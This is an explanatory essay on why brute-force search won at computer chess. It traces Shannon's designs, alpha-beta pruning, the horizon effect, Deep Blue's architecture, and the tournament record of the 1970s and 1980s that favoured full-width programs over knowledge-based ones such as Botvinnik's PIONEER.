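# Why brute-force search won at chess and other AI challenges, and what was lost

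## What did the founders of AI hope to learn from chess?

Several founders of artificial intelligence (AI) research hoped to learn how people think by building a machine that played chess well. They supposed that such a machine would have to think, or do something close to it. Work on computer chess began in the late 1940s, when only a handful of electronic computers existed. Its best-known event came in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Deep Blue won mainly by brute force, examining very many possibilities with little selection among them. Large-scale search has also beaten people at other games and settled questions in mathematics.

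An engine is a program that chooses moves in a game. A ply is one move by one player, so a full move in chess, White's and then Black's, is two plies. The game tree is the set of all move sequences that can follow from a position. It has one branch for each legal move, each of which splits into a branch for every legal reply, and so on until the games end.

### Why chess

People connected chess machines with questions about the mind long before computers. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, traces the link back to the Mechanical Turk, a supposed automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1770. It toured for 84 years with a human player hidden inside. Charles Babbage played two games against it and later sketched his own chess machine. Many people regarded chess as the summit of human intellect and took skill at it as a sign of general intelligence,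 so a machine that really played well would seem to share in something essentially human.

Claude Shannon, the Bell Telephone Laboratories mathematician who founded information theory, gave the practical reasons for starting with chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950), the first published article on the subject. He thought chess was ideal because its rules define exactly which moves are legal and what counts as winning, it was neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, and its separate squares and moves suited a digital machine. He conceded that the problem was "perhaps of no practical importance", but he hoped that solving it would help with others, such as translating languages, routing telephone calls, making simple military decisions and orchestrating a melody. These problems all involve things other than numbers, require a kind of judgement and a good deal of trial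 and error, and have answers that are better or worse rather than right or wrong.

Chess also had a large literature, because players had been recording and analysing games for centuries. Ensmenger points out that AI researchers inherited this literature, along with the tournaments, the enthusiasts and the notation. A programmer who wanted to know what an expert would do in a given position could often look it up.

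The game's measure of skill arrived a little later. Around 1960 Arpad Elo, a physicist and tournament player, devised the rating scale that carries his name. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the stronger player should expect to score a fraction

E = 1/(1 + 10^(-D/400))

of the points, counting a win as one and a draw as half. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. After each game both ratings shift in proportion to the gap between the actual result and the expected one, so a player with the wrong rating drifts towards the right one. The grandmaster title requires 2500, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. Programs, according to ChessBase, rose from roughly 1400 in 1970 to almost 4000, though the strongest now play mostly one another and their numbers do not sit on quite the same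 scale as human ones. Few other skills allow this kind of bookkeeping. Scientific American's *The Expert Mind* makes the contrast with teaching and business management, where expertise surely exists but is hard to measure, and credits measurability with making chess the leading test bed for theories of thinking.

### Playing well and playing perfectly

An Elo rating compares players with one another but doesn't measure how far any of them is from perfect play. A program could beat every person alive at a game without anyone knowing the game's result under perfect play. Solving a game means proving that result, which is a much stronger achievement than beating the best humans.

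With perfect play, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, because the game involves no chance, both players see everything, and the rules force every game to end. In principle, one could find out which by following every branch of the game tree to its end and working backwards. Shannon showed why this was impractical. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 10^3 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120 sequences. He wrote that a machine checking one sequence per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, though the correct figure is nearer 10^106. A dictionary with the right move for every position would need roughly 10^43 entries.

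Some results about games can be proved without search. Shannon imagined chess with one extra rule, that a player may pass. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black now faces the mirror image of a position in which White had no winning move, so Black has none either. This proves that White can always get at least a draw, but it doesn't help White choose a move. In Nim, a game of taking matches from piles, a short rule about the pile sizes written in binary identifies every lost position, so perfect play takes some arithmetic but nothing that most people would call thought. Westinghouse had already exhibited a machine that played Nim perfectly.

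Shannon thought it impractical to build a machine that played perfect chess and trivial to build one that merely played legal moves, so he aimed for "a skilful game, perhaps comparable to that of a good human player". Nobody has solved chess since, and Deep Blue's win did not bring a solution closer.

### Shannon's dilemma and his two designs

Shannon also had a philosophical reason for choosing chess. People generally believe that skilful chess requires thinking, so if a machine played skilfully, we would have to either admit "the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". Shannon was describing a common opinion and how a skilful machine would challenge it. Ensmenger goes further and takes him to mean that chess mastery indicates general intelligence.

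The argument seems sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't settle whether a machine that wins at chess is thinking or whether chess never needed thought. The moves would be the same in either case. How the machine chooses its moves is better evidence, and Shannon described two ways it could do this. Both methods look some number of moves ahead and then apply an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without looking any further.

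A Type A program, later called full-width search, considers every legal move, every reply to it, and so on down to a fixed depth. Shannon expected it to be slow and weak. Three moves by each side produce about 10^9 positions, so even at a microsecond per position the machine would spend more than 16 minutes on a move. It would also stop at the set depth even in the middle of an exchange of queens. The formula would then score one side as a queen ahead when the other was about to recapture.

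Shannon proposed two changes to make a program selective, or Type B. The first was a test for whether a position is quiet, with no piece hanging and no exchange in progress. The program would follow each line until it reached a quiet position, going at least two moves deep and perhaps never more than ten. The second was a screening function to choose which moves to examine. It would score checks, captures, attacks and developing moves high, defensive moves in the middle and most others low, and the standard would rise as the program searched deeper. Shannon saw that a careless screen would discard moves that put a piece where the opponent can take it, which look bad at first sight but are often very strong.

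The case for selective search came from human players. Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist, had asked chess masters to choose a move while describing their analysis aloud. In the experiment Shannon cites, the master examined 16 variations and 44 positions in all, whereas a Type A machine would score about a billion positions to look three moves ahead. Early programmers mostly agreed with Shannon, and according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, Type B remained the more popular approach until the 1970s.

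Shannon was not satisfied even with Type B. He wrote that it still seemed to rely too much on "brute force", like a beginner with enormous energy for calculation and no experience of the game. A master knows hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations, and when a position resembles one of them, the master concentrates on the lines most likely to work. Shannon believed that a program built on such knowledge would be much more efficient, but the knowledge was hard to write down. A person can grasp a general principle from one or two examples, whereas a computer of that period needed an exact description that included every limitation and special case.

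Chess programs continued to combine search with evaluation through all of these refinements. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) finds the same two parts in Deep Blue and remembers wondering "Could intelligence be so simple?" as a student writing game programs.

### Good moves for human reasons

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon came to chess with a different purpose. Newell and Shaw worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and Simon was a social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell aimed steadily from the autumn of 1955 to understand and model the human mind through computer simulation. Their chess program was an early product of that effort, alongside the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems, and the General Problem Solver.

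Their 1958 paper, *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*, describes a program organised around familiar chess goals, such as keeping the king safe, maintaining material balance and controlling the centre. Each goal had its own routine for proposing moves, and the program analysed only those moves. It could then choose the first acceptable move instead of searching for the best one. Simon thought that people make most decisions this way because they lack the time and information to do better. Each of the program's moves came with the kind of reason a human player might give. Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, calls it the first program that aimed to imitate how human grandmasters play.

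Given this aim, Newell, Shaw and Simon might have learned far more about the mind from a mediocre program that considered the moves people consider, and made the mistakes people make, than from a very strong one that chose its moves in some inhuman way. Simon pursued this aim for years. In *Skill in Chess* (1973), Simon and Chase look back on a theory of how expert players discover checkmating combinations. Simon and others had turned the theory into a program called MATER and tested it against further evidence.

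Simon also expected computers to become strong chess players soon. In November 1957 he gave a talk to operations researchers, which he had written with Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces much of it. Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". A computer would also discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics found beautiful, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. The talk's main claim was that researchers were discovering how people use heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but guarantee nothing, to solve problems for which no workable calculation exists. Simon saw the chess and psychology forecasts as connected because the same theory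 would explain how people solve problems and provide the machine's methods.

A computer chess champion took forty years to arrive instead of the predicted ten. In an email exchange the year after Kasparov's defeat (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), Simon nonetheless called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

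### The fruit fly

Chess became known as the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of AI. Early twentieth-century geneticists bred fruit flies by the thousand because they are cheap and reproduce quickly, and what they learned about heredity applied far beyond flies. On this view, chess was a small, convenient system for studying intelligence in general. In a working note, *Chess as the Drosophila of artificial intelligence* (1982), the AI pioneer John McCarthy explained the idea as a claim that chess is a suitable setting for much of the experimenting needed to make machines behave intelligently.

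McCarthy got the phrase from Alexander Kronrod, a mathematician at the Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow, who used it to defend his computer time. Ensmenger gives the usual date for the remark, 1965. McCarthy (1989) recalled that Kronrod may have made it to physicists who resented losing the machine to a chess match, "probably in 1966", during the contest by telegraph between a Moscow program and one that McCarthy had brought to Stanford. Chessprogramming wiki's *Stanford-ITEP Match* dates the challenge to 1965 and the start of play to 22 November 1966. If McCarthy remembered the occasion correctly, Kronrod made the remark no earlier than that November, and the usual date may be that of the challenge. According to Ensmenger, Simon and Chase first put the analogy in print in 1973.

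Taken literally, the analogy between chess and the fruit fly makes playing strength secondary, since geneticists did not set out to breed the best possible fly. McCarthy later complained that computer chess researchers had made playing strength their goal.

### Two goals that seemed like one

Building a strong chess player and explaining human thought are separate goals, and a program can achieve one without the other. This was easy to overlook in the 1950s, when the only strong players anyone could study were people. Although Newell, Shaw and Simon were interested in human reasoning, their 1958 paper conflated the two goals. They argued that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". (Ensmenger misattributes the line to Simon and Chase in 1973.) The inference holds only if a machine has to do roughly what people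 do in order to succeed.

The British psychiatrist Eliot Slater had come close to stating that premise. In *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950), a paper for a London symposium on information theory, he wrote that if human and mechanical players are to play the same game, their guiding concepts must have "a certain equivalence". But the rules of chess require only legal moves, so two players can play each other without sharing any idea of why a move is good. Slater's guess was still reasonable at the time, because no machine had yet played a serious game.

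Shannon admired the chess master's store of patterns and hoped someone would program it, but he ended his article by denying that "we should design the strategy in our own image". He thought the strategy should suit the computer, which was fast and accurate but poor at analysis and recognition. It should therefore "make more use of brutal calculation than humans", he wrote, with a little selection to limit the possible variations, which grew a thousandfold with each move.

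## How does a brute-force engine choose a move?

A brute-force engine lists the legal moves in a position, tries each one on an internal board, and does the same for every reply. It stops after some number of plies, scores the positions it reached, and works back from those scores to choose a move. Shannon expected this full-width search to be slow and weak. Within about ten years of his article, programmers had a way to skip most of the tree without changing the result. Without this method, Deep Blue would have looked only about half as far ahead.

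### Listing moves and scoring positions

A program stores the board as numbers. In Shannon's scheme, an empty square is 0, White's six kinds of piece are 1 to 6, and Black's are −1 to −6. To list the moves, the program takes each piece of the side to move and follows the squares it can reach until something blocks it. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives an average of about 35 legal moves per position, slightly more than Shannon's 30. Some programs produce the whole list at once to sort it and try the most promising moves first. Programs for computers with little memory often produce one move at a time, which saves space but limits the sorting.

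The evaluation function then scores the positions where the program stops. In Shannon's example, the score is a simple difference:

f = (White's points) − (Black's points).

Each side gets 200 points for its king, 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or a knight, and 1 for a pawn. It also gets 0.1 for every legal move and loses 0.5 for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn. The king is worth more than everything else put together, so checkmate outweighs any other gain. Suppose White has an extra knight and ten more legal moves, while Black has two extra pawns. White's total minus Black's is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, the same as if White's only advantage were two extra pawns.

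Shannon called the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates, and he thought that probably any principle of chess had exceptions in particular positions. If the formula were exact, a program could look one ply ahead and play the move with the best score. Search makes up for the formula's crudeness, since a simple count of pieces is much more reliable after the captures than before them.

### Minimax and alpha-beta on a small tree

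Suppose White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The program looks no further than these replies and scores the resulting positions from White's side, so White wants a high score and Black wants a low one.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value to White |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 4 | 3 |
| B | 2, not examined, not examined | at most 2 |
| C | 6, 4, 7 | 4 |

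If White plays A, Black will choose the reply that scores 3, so A is worth 3. The 5 is irrelevant because Black has no reason to allow it. C is worth 4 for the same reason, and White plays C. This rule is minimax: choose the move with the best result, assuming that the opponent always replies as well as possible. In symbols, the value of the position is

max over i of [min over j of f(i, j)],

where i runs over White's moves and j over Black's replies. A deeper search adds more layers, taking the maximum wherever White is to move and the minimum wherever Black is.

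The program scored only seven of the nine positions. Before reaching B, it had found that A guarantees White 3. Black's first reply to B scored 2. Black can always choose that reply, so B is worth at most 2 and White will prefer A to B. White would still play C whatever the other two replies to B scored, even if they won White a queen.

This is alpha-beta pruning. The program carries two numbers through the tree: alpha, the score White can already guarantee, and beta, the score Black can already hold White to. When alpha equals or exceeds beta, good players have no reason to enter the position, and the program stops searching it. In the example, alpha is 3 when the program starts on B, and the first reply lowers beta to 2. *The α-β Heuristic* (Edwards and Hart, 1963), a memo from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), states the rule for both players, since Black can reject lines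 in the same way.

Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chips, points out that human players have implicitly pruned this way for ages. A player who sees that a move loses the queen doesn't study the opponent's other replies. This kind of pruning also has roots in research on modelling human thought. Marsland traces it in print to the 1958 chess paper by Newell, Shaw and Simon, and in unpublished form to McCarthy's group at MIT.

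Shannon preferred selective search, which discards moves because they look bad. Programmers call this forward pruning. Alpha-beta discards a branch only after proving that it can't change the result, so it always finds the same value as a full minimax search to the same depth.

### How much pruning can save

The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If it had started with C, it would have had a guaranteed 4, and one reply each would have been enough to reject A and B, so it would have scored five positions. If it had tried B, then A, then C, it would have scored all nine.

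For a tree with b moves in every position and a depth of d plies, the smallest possible number of final positions, or leaves, is

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets mean that d/2 is rounded up in the first term and down in the second. Marsland credits the most elegant proof to Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*. Edwards and Hart had already given the same count, which they attributed to Levin, with a four-ply example in which 17 of the 81 leaves are enough.

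The formula comes from combining two proofs. Proving that the small tree is worth at least 4 requires checking one good White move, C, and all three replies to it. Proving that it is worth at most 4 requires finding one good Black reply to each of White's three moves. Each proof uses three leaves, but both use the leaf reached by C and its best reply, so together they need five. In a deeper tree, each proof still follows one move at half of the plies and every move at the other half, so the exponent falls from d to about d/2. With perfect ordering, a program can therefore search about twice as deep with the same effort.

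For chess, with b = 35 and d = 12, alpha-beta examines about 3.7 billion leaves with the best move ordering and about 3.4 × 10^18 with the worst, which is as many as without pruning. At Deep Blue's average speed of 126 million positions a second, the smaller search would take about half a minute and the larger about 850 years.

### Trying the best moves first

No program can order the moves perfectly, because that would require finding the best move before searching. But even a rough ordering helps a lot. A capture often refutes a bad move, so programs usually try captures early. Many also keep a short list of moves that have just refuted other lines at the same depth and try those next, since the same threat often refutes more than one bad move.

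Iterative deepening uses the results of shallower searches to make better guesses about which moves to try first. The program searches to one ply, then starts again and searches to two, then three, and so on until its time runs out, so it always has a move ready when it has to play. The shallow searches add little time because each extra ply multiplies the work several times over. In Marsland's tests, iterative deepening took only about 5% longer than searching directly to the full depth, even without any table of earlier results.

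Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position. For example, White can advance a pawn and then develop a knight, or do the two in the opposite order. A transposition table stores positions the program has already searched, along with the score, the best move and the depth of the search. If the program reaches one of these positions again and the earlier search went deep enough, it can reuse the score. If the earlier search was too shallow, it can still try the stored move first. According to Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* (1991), MIT's Mac Hack used a transposition table by 1967.

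To look up a position quickly, a program usually assigns a random number to each of the 768 combinations of a piece and a square, plus a few for special rules such as castling. It combines the numbers for the pieces on the board with exclusive-or, a bitwise operation in which applying the same number twice cancels it out. The result is the position's address in the table. When a piece moves, the program can update the address without recalculating it from scratch. It applies the number for the piece's old square, which removes it, and then the number for the new square.

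Once a program has found a good move, it usually needs to test only whether another move is better. This saves more work because proving that a move is worse is easier than finding its exact value. If the move does turn out to be better, the program may have to search it again. Marsland found that combining these tests with iterative deepening and tables of earlier results came close to the minimal tree when the search depth was an odd number of plies.

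### Quiet positions and the horizon effect

If the program stops searching in the middle of an exchange, its score for the position can be badly wrong. Shannon had proposed following each line to a quiet position, and later programs do this with a quiescence search, a second, narrower search that starts where the main one ends. In its simplest form, it considers only captures. At each step, the side to move can make a capture or accept the position's current score, and the line ends when one side accepts or runs out of captures.

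Quiescence search improves play a great deal for the computation it takes. It usually multiplies the number of positions by two to four, according to Hsu, who cites an early measurement in which it improved a program's play as much as four extra plies of ordinary search. Four extra plies can multiply the positions by a thousand. Deciding which moves to include is difficult. Captures are obvious candidates and checks are reasonable ones, but a quiet move that traps a piece can be just as decisive, and Marsland noted in 1986 that no theory existed for choosing among them.

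Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion turned computer scientist, described the resulting errors in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973) and named them the horizon effect. In the main example from his 1974 thesis, a Black pawn attacks a White bishop at the edge of the board. The bishop can retreat, but another pawn will then advance and trap it. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* remarks that any human player can see at once that the bishop is lost.

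The program in the example searches three plies, then runs a quiescence search, which looks only at captures. It first tries retreating the bishop. Black advances the trapping pawn, White makes some other move, and the quiescence search finds that Black can take the bishop. The program then finds an alternative, a pawn move that attacks a Black knight. Black takes the pawn, and White retreats the bishop on the third ply. Black's trapping move would come on the fourth ply, but the quiescence search omits it because it isn't a capture. The program therefore scores the bishop as safe and gives up a pawn for nothing.

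On the next turn the bishop is still in trouble, and the program looks for something else to throw away. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

The limit on search depth can also make a program take a small gain too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White has a pawn close to becoming a queen. Pushing it at once wins a knight, which Black has to give up to stop the pawn. A slower bishop manoeuvre would prevent that defence and force the pawn through, but the new queen would appear after the three-ply search had ended, so the program pushes the pawn at once.

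Searching deeper fixes any particular example, but it only moves the horizon further away. Berliner argued that a program should treat moves near the end of its search the same way as moves near the start, and he concluded that the most successful programs of 1973 could never reach master level because of their structure. Deep Blue later played well above that level with the flaw still present, and its builders acknowledged that switching between two kinds of search within the machine could itself cause horizon effects.

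### Deep Blue

Deep Blue grew out of a student project at Carnegie Mellon University. Its predecessor, Deep Thought, became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play in 1988, and part of the team moved to IBM soon afterwards. The builders give the most detailed account of the final machine in Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), *Deep Blue*. It played two matches against Kasparov:

| | February 1996 | May 1997 |
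|---|---|---|
| Chess chips | 216 | 480 |
| Positions per second | 50–100 million | 126 million on average in searches longer than a minute |
| Evaluation features | about 6,400 | over 8,000 |
| Result for Deep Blue | lost 4–2 | won 3.5–2.5 |

The 1997 machine had 30 general-purpose processors, each controlling 16 chess chips. In a typical twelve-ply search, one processor handled the first four plies, all 30 shared the next four, and the chips searched the last four and ran the quiescence search. Hsu explains that the number of positions grew about a thousandfold with every four plies, which is close to the 35², or 1,225, that alpha-beta predicts when moves are well ordered. The general-purpose processors therefore handled less than 1% of the positions, even though they covered the first eight of the twelve plies.

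Each chip contained an array of 64 cells, one for each square of the chessboard. To find a capture, the cells holding the moving side's pieces sent signals along the lines those pieces attacked, and a circuit selected the most valuable enemy piece the signals reached. That piece's cell then sent signals in reverse, and the circuit selected the least valuable piece that could capture it. A pawn taking a queen therefore came first, which is the order alpha-beta needs. Because all the cells worked at once, the chip in effect computed every move in the time it took to produce one.

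Many accounts, including Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, and Hsu's article, put Deep Blue's speed at 200 million positions a second. Campbell and colleagues report that speeds close to 200 million were typical in quiet positions, but that the average was about 100 million in sharp positions full of threats. Over the whole 1997 match, the average was 126 million in searches that lasted more than a minute, and the highest sustained speed was 330 million.

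At 126 million positions a second, Deep Blue examined about 23 billion in three minutes. Its builders estimate that it searched every line to an average depth of 12.2 plies in that time. Without pruning, 23 billion positions would not have covered even seven plies. The total is only about six times the best-case count for twelve plies. This rough comparison probably understates how well the pruning worked, because the best-case formula counts only the leaves of a tree with the same depth everywhere, whereas Deep Blue's total also includes the positions on the way to the leaves, the quiescence search, and many lines that went far beyond twelve plies.

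Deep Blue also had help in the opening and the endgame. Joel Benjamin and three other grandmasters prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand. Beyond the book, Deep Blue used a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games to adjust, by up to half a pawn, the scores of moves that strong players had chosen. For the endgame, it had databases that gave the result of perfect play for all positions with five pieces or fewer and some with six. In the 1997 match, none of the opening preparation aimed at Kasparov came up, and only the fourth game came close to needing the databases.

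### Was Deep Blue really brute force?

Marsland suggests the term "brute force" for programs that search every move to a fixed depth, with no selective stage before the quiescence search. Deep Blue doesn't fit that definition. Its builders wanted a "highly non-uniform" search, partly because Deep Thought had lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, who had clearly looked further ahead along the lines that mattered. Kasparov's attacking style was another reason. They also wanted "insurance" against simple mistakes, so they had the machine search every line to a reasonable minimum depth.

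To search important lines more deeply, Deep Blue tracked credit for each player. A line earned credit when it contained forcing moves, such as a serious threat with only one good answer. An answer counted as forced if it scored much better than every alternative. Once a player's credit reached two plies, the program used some of it to extend the line. For example, a credit of 2.5 extended the line by one ply, and 3.25 extended it by two. Triggering an extension usually took a series of forcing moves, which kept the search from growing out of control.

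The builders found that these extensions typically reduced Deep Blue's full-width search depth by two plies, but they let it follow some lines much further. The builders tested a smaller version of the machine on two positions from the 1997 match and estimated that a twelve-ply search reached 30 to 40 plies along its longest lines.

Deep Blue also contained a lot of chess knowledge. Shannon's example formula had about ten terms, while Deep Blue's chips could recognise about 8,000 patterns, from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated arrangements around the king. For example, a rook is usually strongest on an open file, which has no pawns in its way, and a pawn can open a file by capturing an enemy pawn on the next one. If a rook stood behind a pawn that might soon do this, Deep Blue gave it about half the bonus for being on an open file. Campbell and colleagues say this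 feature was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match, which Deep Blue won.

The builders spent the vast majority of their time between the two matches on this evaluation function. They thought the search was already good enough, and they left the code that divided it among the chips largely unchanged, even though it was inefficient. They estimated that the full machine achieved only about 8% to 12% of the ideal speed-up from 480 chips. Hsu says more programming could have made it two to four times faster, but the team preferred to put that effort into chess knowledge. In his conference slides, he wrote, "Chip speed is secondary" (Hsu, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*).

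The Deep Blue team had good reason to doubt that speed would be enough. Kasparov had been level with the 1996 machine after four games, then worked out its weaknesses and won the last two easily. An early test of the new chip also suggested that speed wasn't all that mattered. Because of a hardware fault and a reduced clock speed, a single chip was running at 7% to 14% of its normal rate, about as fast as the best commercial program on a personal computer. It won all ten games it played against two leading commercial programs. Its advantage can't have come from raw speed, though ten games aren't enough to separate the effect of its evaluation from that of its search method. Hsu also warns that the chip repeatedly exploited the same weaknesses in its opponents, so the score is weak evidence of its strength against people.

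Even so, "brute force" seems a fair label for how Deep Blue found its moves. The master in de Groot's experiment examined 44 positions before choosing a move. Deep Blue examined about 500 million times as many, most of which no competent player would consider. Hsu reports that in a twelve-ply brute-force search, 60% to 90% of the final positions are out of balance by more than a pawn, because the search includes so many terrible moves. Deep Blue had a few rules for skipping moves, including one that ignored irrelevant moves in the last plies before the quiescence search, but its builders had not adopted the more powerful pruning methods that other researchers were developing.

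Deep Blue's selectivity also depended on brute force. A grandmaster may recognise a forced move at a glance, but Deep Blue usually identified one by searching the alternatives and comparing their scores. Its builders describe this as using the machine's enormous search power to make the search more selective. Most of the knowledge that grandmasters helped to put into Deep Blue was used to judge positions the search had reached, and it had much less influence on which positions the machine examined.

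The matches can't show how much each part contributed. Campbell and colleagues call the search capacity, non-uniform search and evaluation function critical, but don't rank them. Between 1996 and 1997 they more than doubled the number of chips and redesigned the evaluation function, so the better result could have come from either change, or from chance over six games.

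## Why did searching every move beat knowing more about chess?

For about fifteen years, selective search seemed like the better approach. Shannon had recommended it, and the best American programs of the late 1960s and early 1970s examined only the moves that seemed promising. Full-width programs, which examined every move, then replaced them, and by 1980 few strong programs were still selective. The contests of these years compared the two designs much more often than Deep Blue's two matches could.

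| Year | Contest | Winner | Winner's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | Moscow against Stanford | Moscow | full-width |
| 1970–72 | Three North American championships | Northwestern's Chess 3.x | selective |
| 1973 | North American championship | Northwestern's Chess 4.0 | full-width |
| 1974 | World championship for computers | Kaissa | full-width |
| 1977 | World championship | Chess 4.6 | full-width |
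| 1980 | World championship | Belle, after a playoff | full-width |
| 1983 | World championship | Cray Blitz | full-width |
| 1986 | World championship | Cray Blitz, after a four-way tie | full-width |
| 1989 | World championship | Deep Thought | full-width, with extensions |

### Selective programs in front

The first program to play complete games of chess ran on an IBM 704 in 1957. Alex Bernstein and his colleagues had it pick seven plausible moves in each position and look four plies ahead, which gave 7^4 = 2,401 final positions to score. Searching every legal move to the same depth would have given about 1.5 million. Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, wrote that the programs of this period could at best beat beginners.

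In the first match between chess programs, Moscow's program considered every legal move, while Stanford's, which Alan Kotok and other MIT students had developed, kept only a few in each position. Moscow won 3–1. Four games between programs on different machines are weak evidence that considering every move was the better method. Berliner recalled that the quality of play attracted little attention.

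MIT's Mac Hack attracted attention. It played better than every earlier program and most casual players, according to Marsland's short history in a collection with a preface by Thompson (1990). Mac Hack entered human tournaments and earned a class C rating, just below the median for tournament players. Much of its chess knowledge was in its plausible-move generator, which ranked the legal moves in a position and discarded the least promising.

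In a progress report accompanying ACM's *Fourth United States Computer Chess Championship* (1973), the programmer Richard Cichelli compares selective-search programs with TECH, a brute-force program from Carnegie Mellon. TECH scored as many as 500,000 final positions by counting material and spent less than 5% of its time on chess knowledge. Mac Hack and Northwestern University's Chess 3.6 scored fewer than 20,000. Yet the Northwestern program had won the last three championships without losing a game, so the results up to early 1973 favored selective search.

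### The switch in 1973

David Slate and Larry Atkin, the main programmers at Northwestern, doubted their program despite its good record. In a 1977 chapter quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*, they compared Chess 3.6 to a dinosaur and wrote that their luck "must soon give out". A primitive formula scored the final positions and chose which moves to examine along the way. The code was so messy that they had trouble finding this formula in the listing, let alone improving it.

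They had also been dissatisfied with their plausible-move generator for years, although it was much like those in other programs. A suggestion from Peter Frey prompted them to reconsider it, and they replaced it with full-width search, "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm". A few months after the rewrite, and with little testing, the new program, Chess 4.0, won the North American championship in August 1973 with three wins and a draw.

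Accounts disagree about when this happened. In *AI as Sport* (Science, 1997), a review of a book by the tournament organiser Monty Newborn, McCarthy wrote that programmers eliminated forward pruning in about 1969, adding in a footnote that Newborn credited the advance to Slate and Atkin in that year. But Slate and Atkin's own chapter describes Chess 3.6, which won the 1972 championship, as "basically a Shannon type B program", and Cichelli's report also describes it as selective. The right date for the Northwestern switch is therefore 1973. Slate and Atkin wrote their original selective program in 1968–69, which may explain the mistake.

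Some of the improvement from Chess 3.6 to Chess 4.0 probably came from changes other than searching every move. The same people wrote both programs, but they made the new code simpler and more modular, so they could adjust its chess judgement more easily. The Chess 4 series also used iterative deepening and a sophisticated transposition table. Wall (2020), in *CHESS x.x Chess Program*, adds that Chess 4.0 gained a library of 5,000 opening positions.

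Berliner drew the opposite lesson from the same period. His thesis, dated March 1974, took the near absence of progress since Mac Hack as a sign that the usual design was close to its limit, and he proposed replacing much of the search with better descriptions of what was happening on the board. No program had yet held a stable rating above class C. But two months before the thesis, Chess 4.0 had scored 4.5 out of 6 in a tournament with fifty human players. Wall gives its performance rating as 1736, which falls in class B. Six games are too few to establish a stable rating, but the stagnation Berliner described was already ending, and full-width search was part of the reason.

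### Belle, Hitech and Deep Thought

Chess 4.0 lost to Chaos, a selective program, at the first world championship in 1974. Kaissa, written by people from the group behind the Moscow program of 1966, beat Chaos and won the championship.

Chaos tied for first place with Thompson's Belle at the 1980 championship, and the playoff was nearly a direct test of the two designs. Belle had special-purpose chess hardware and searched deeper, while Chaos relied on choosing its moves well. Belle won convincingly. Marsland called this "perhaps the best evidence yet" that depth more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge, and he noted that many AI researchers still resisted the idea a decade later. The playoff alone is weak evidence, but its result agreed with those of the preceding years.

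Blitz, the next champion, began as a selective program that used a quick evaluation to discard some moves in every position, but the time this saved was often not worth the risk. On a Cray supercomputer, it could search every move and still keep much of its chess knowledge that took a lot of computing time. Berliner changed course too. In the mid-1980s he led the Carnegie Mellon team that built Hitech, a machine with custom chips for full-width search. Hitech still contained a good deal of pattern knowledge, but used it mainly to score positions.

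Deep Thought, from the same university, won the 1989 world championship convincingly despite several programming errors. That December it won all four games against David Levy, who had been challenging programmers to beat him for twenty years, though it had lost both its games against Kasparov two months earlier. In 1968, when Levy was Scottish champion, McCarthy had told him that a program would beat him within ten years, and according to Dr. Dobb's' *Computer Chess*, Levy bet £500 that it wouldn't. He won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7.

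### Two programs built on knowledge

Mikhail Botvinnik, who was world champion for most of the time from 1948 to 1963, thought that a program should choose moves as a master does. He spent much of the 1970s and 1980s working on such a program, PIONEER, with a team in Moscow. It started from a goal, usually the capture of a piece. It then worked out trajectories, the routes by which a piece could reach its target, and grouped them into zones with the pieces that could help or interfere. Chess Programming Wiki describes the intended search as extremely narrow but deep.

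PIONEER was invited to the 1977 world championship but never played a complete game in public. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Mikhail Botvinnik*, Botvinnik instead published the program's results on selected positions. These are much weaker evidence than games, because a programmer who knows the position can keep adjusting the method until it finds the right move.

Friedel (2020) describes an informal test of PIONEER, Botvinnik's chess program. Friedel, then a science journalist and later a co-founder of ChessBase, visited Botvinnik's team with Thompson in 1982. The team couldn't show them the computer or the program, but explained how its method found the bishop sacrifice with which Botvinnik had beaten José Raúl Capablanca in 1938. Thompson then asked about a position from a 1913 game in which Alexander Alekhine gave up his queen and forced mate. Friedel had quietly removed a white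 pawn from the edge of the board, which made the sacrifice a losing move. Botvinnik noticed the change. His team, working with pencil and paper, concluded that PIONEER would definitely play the sacrifice, and in under two minutes.

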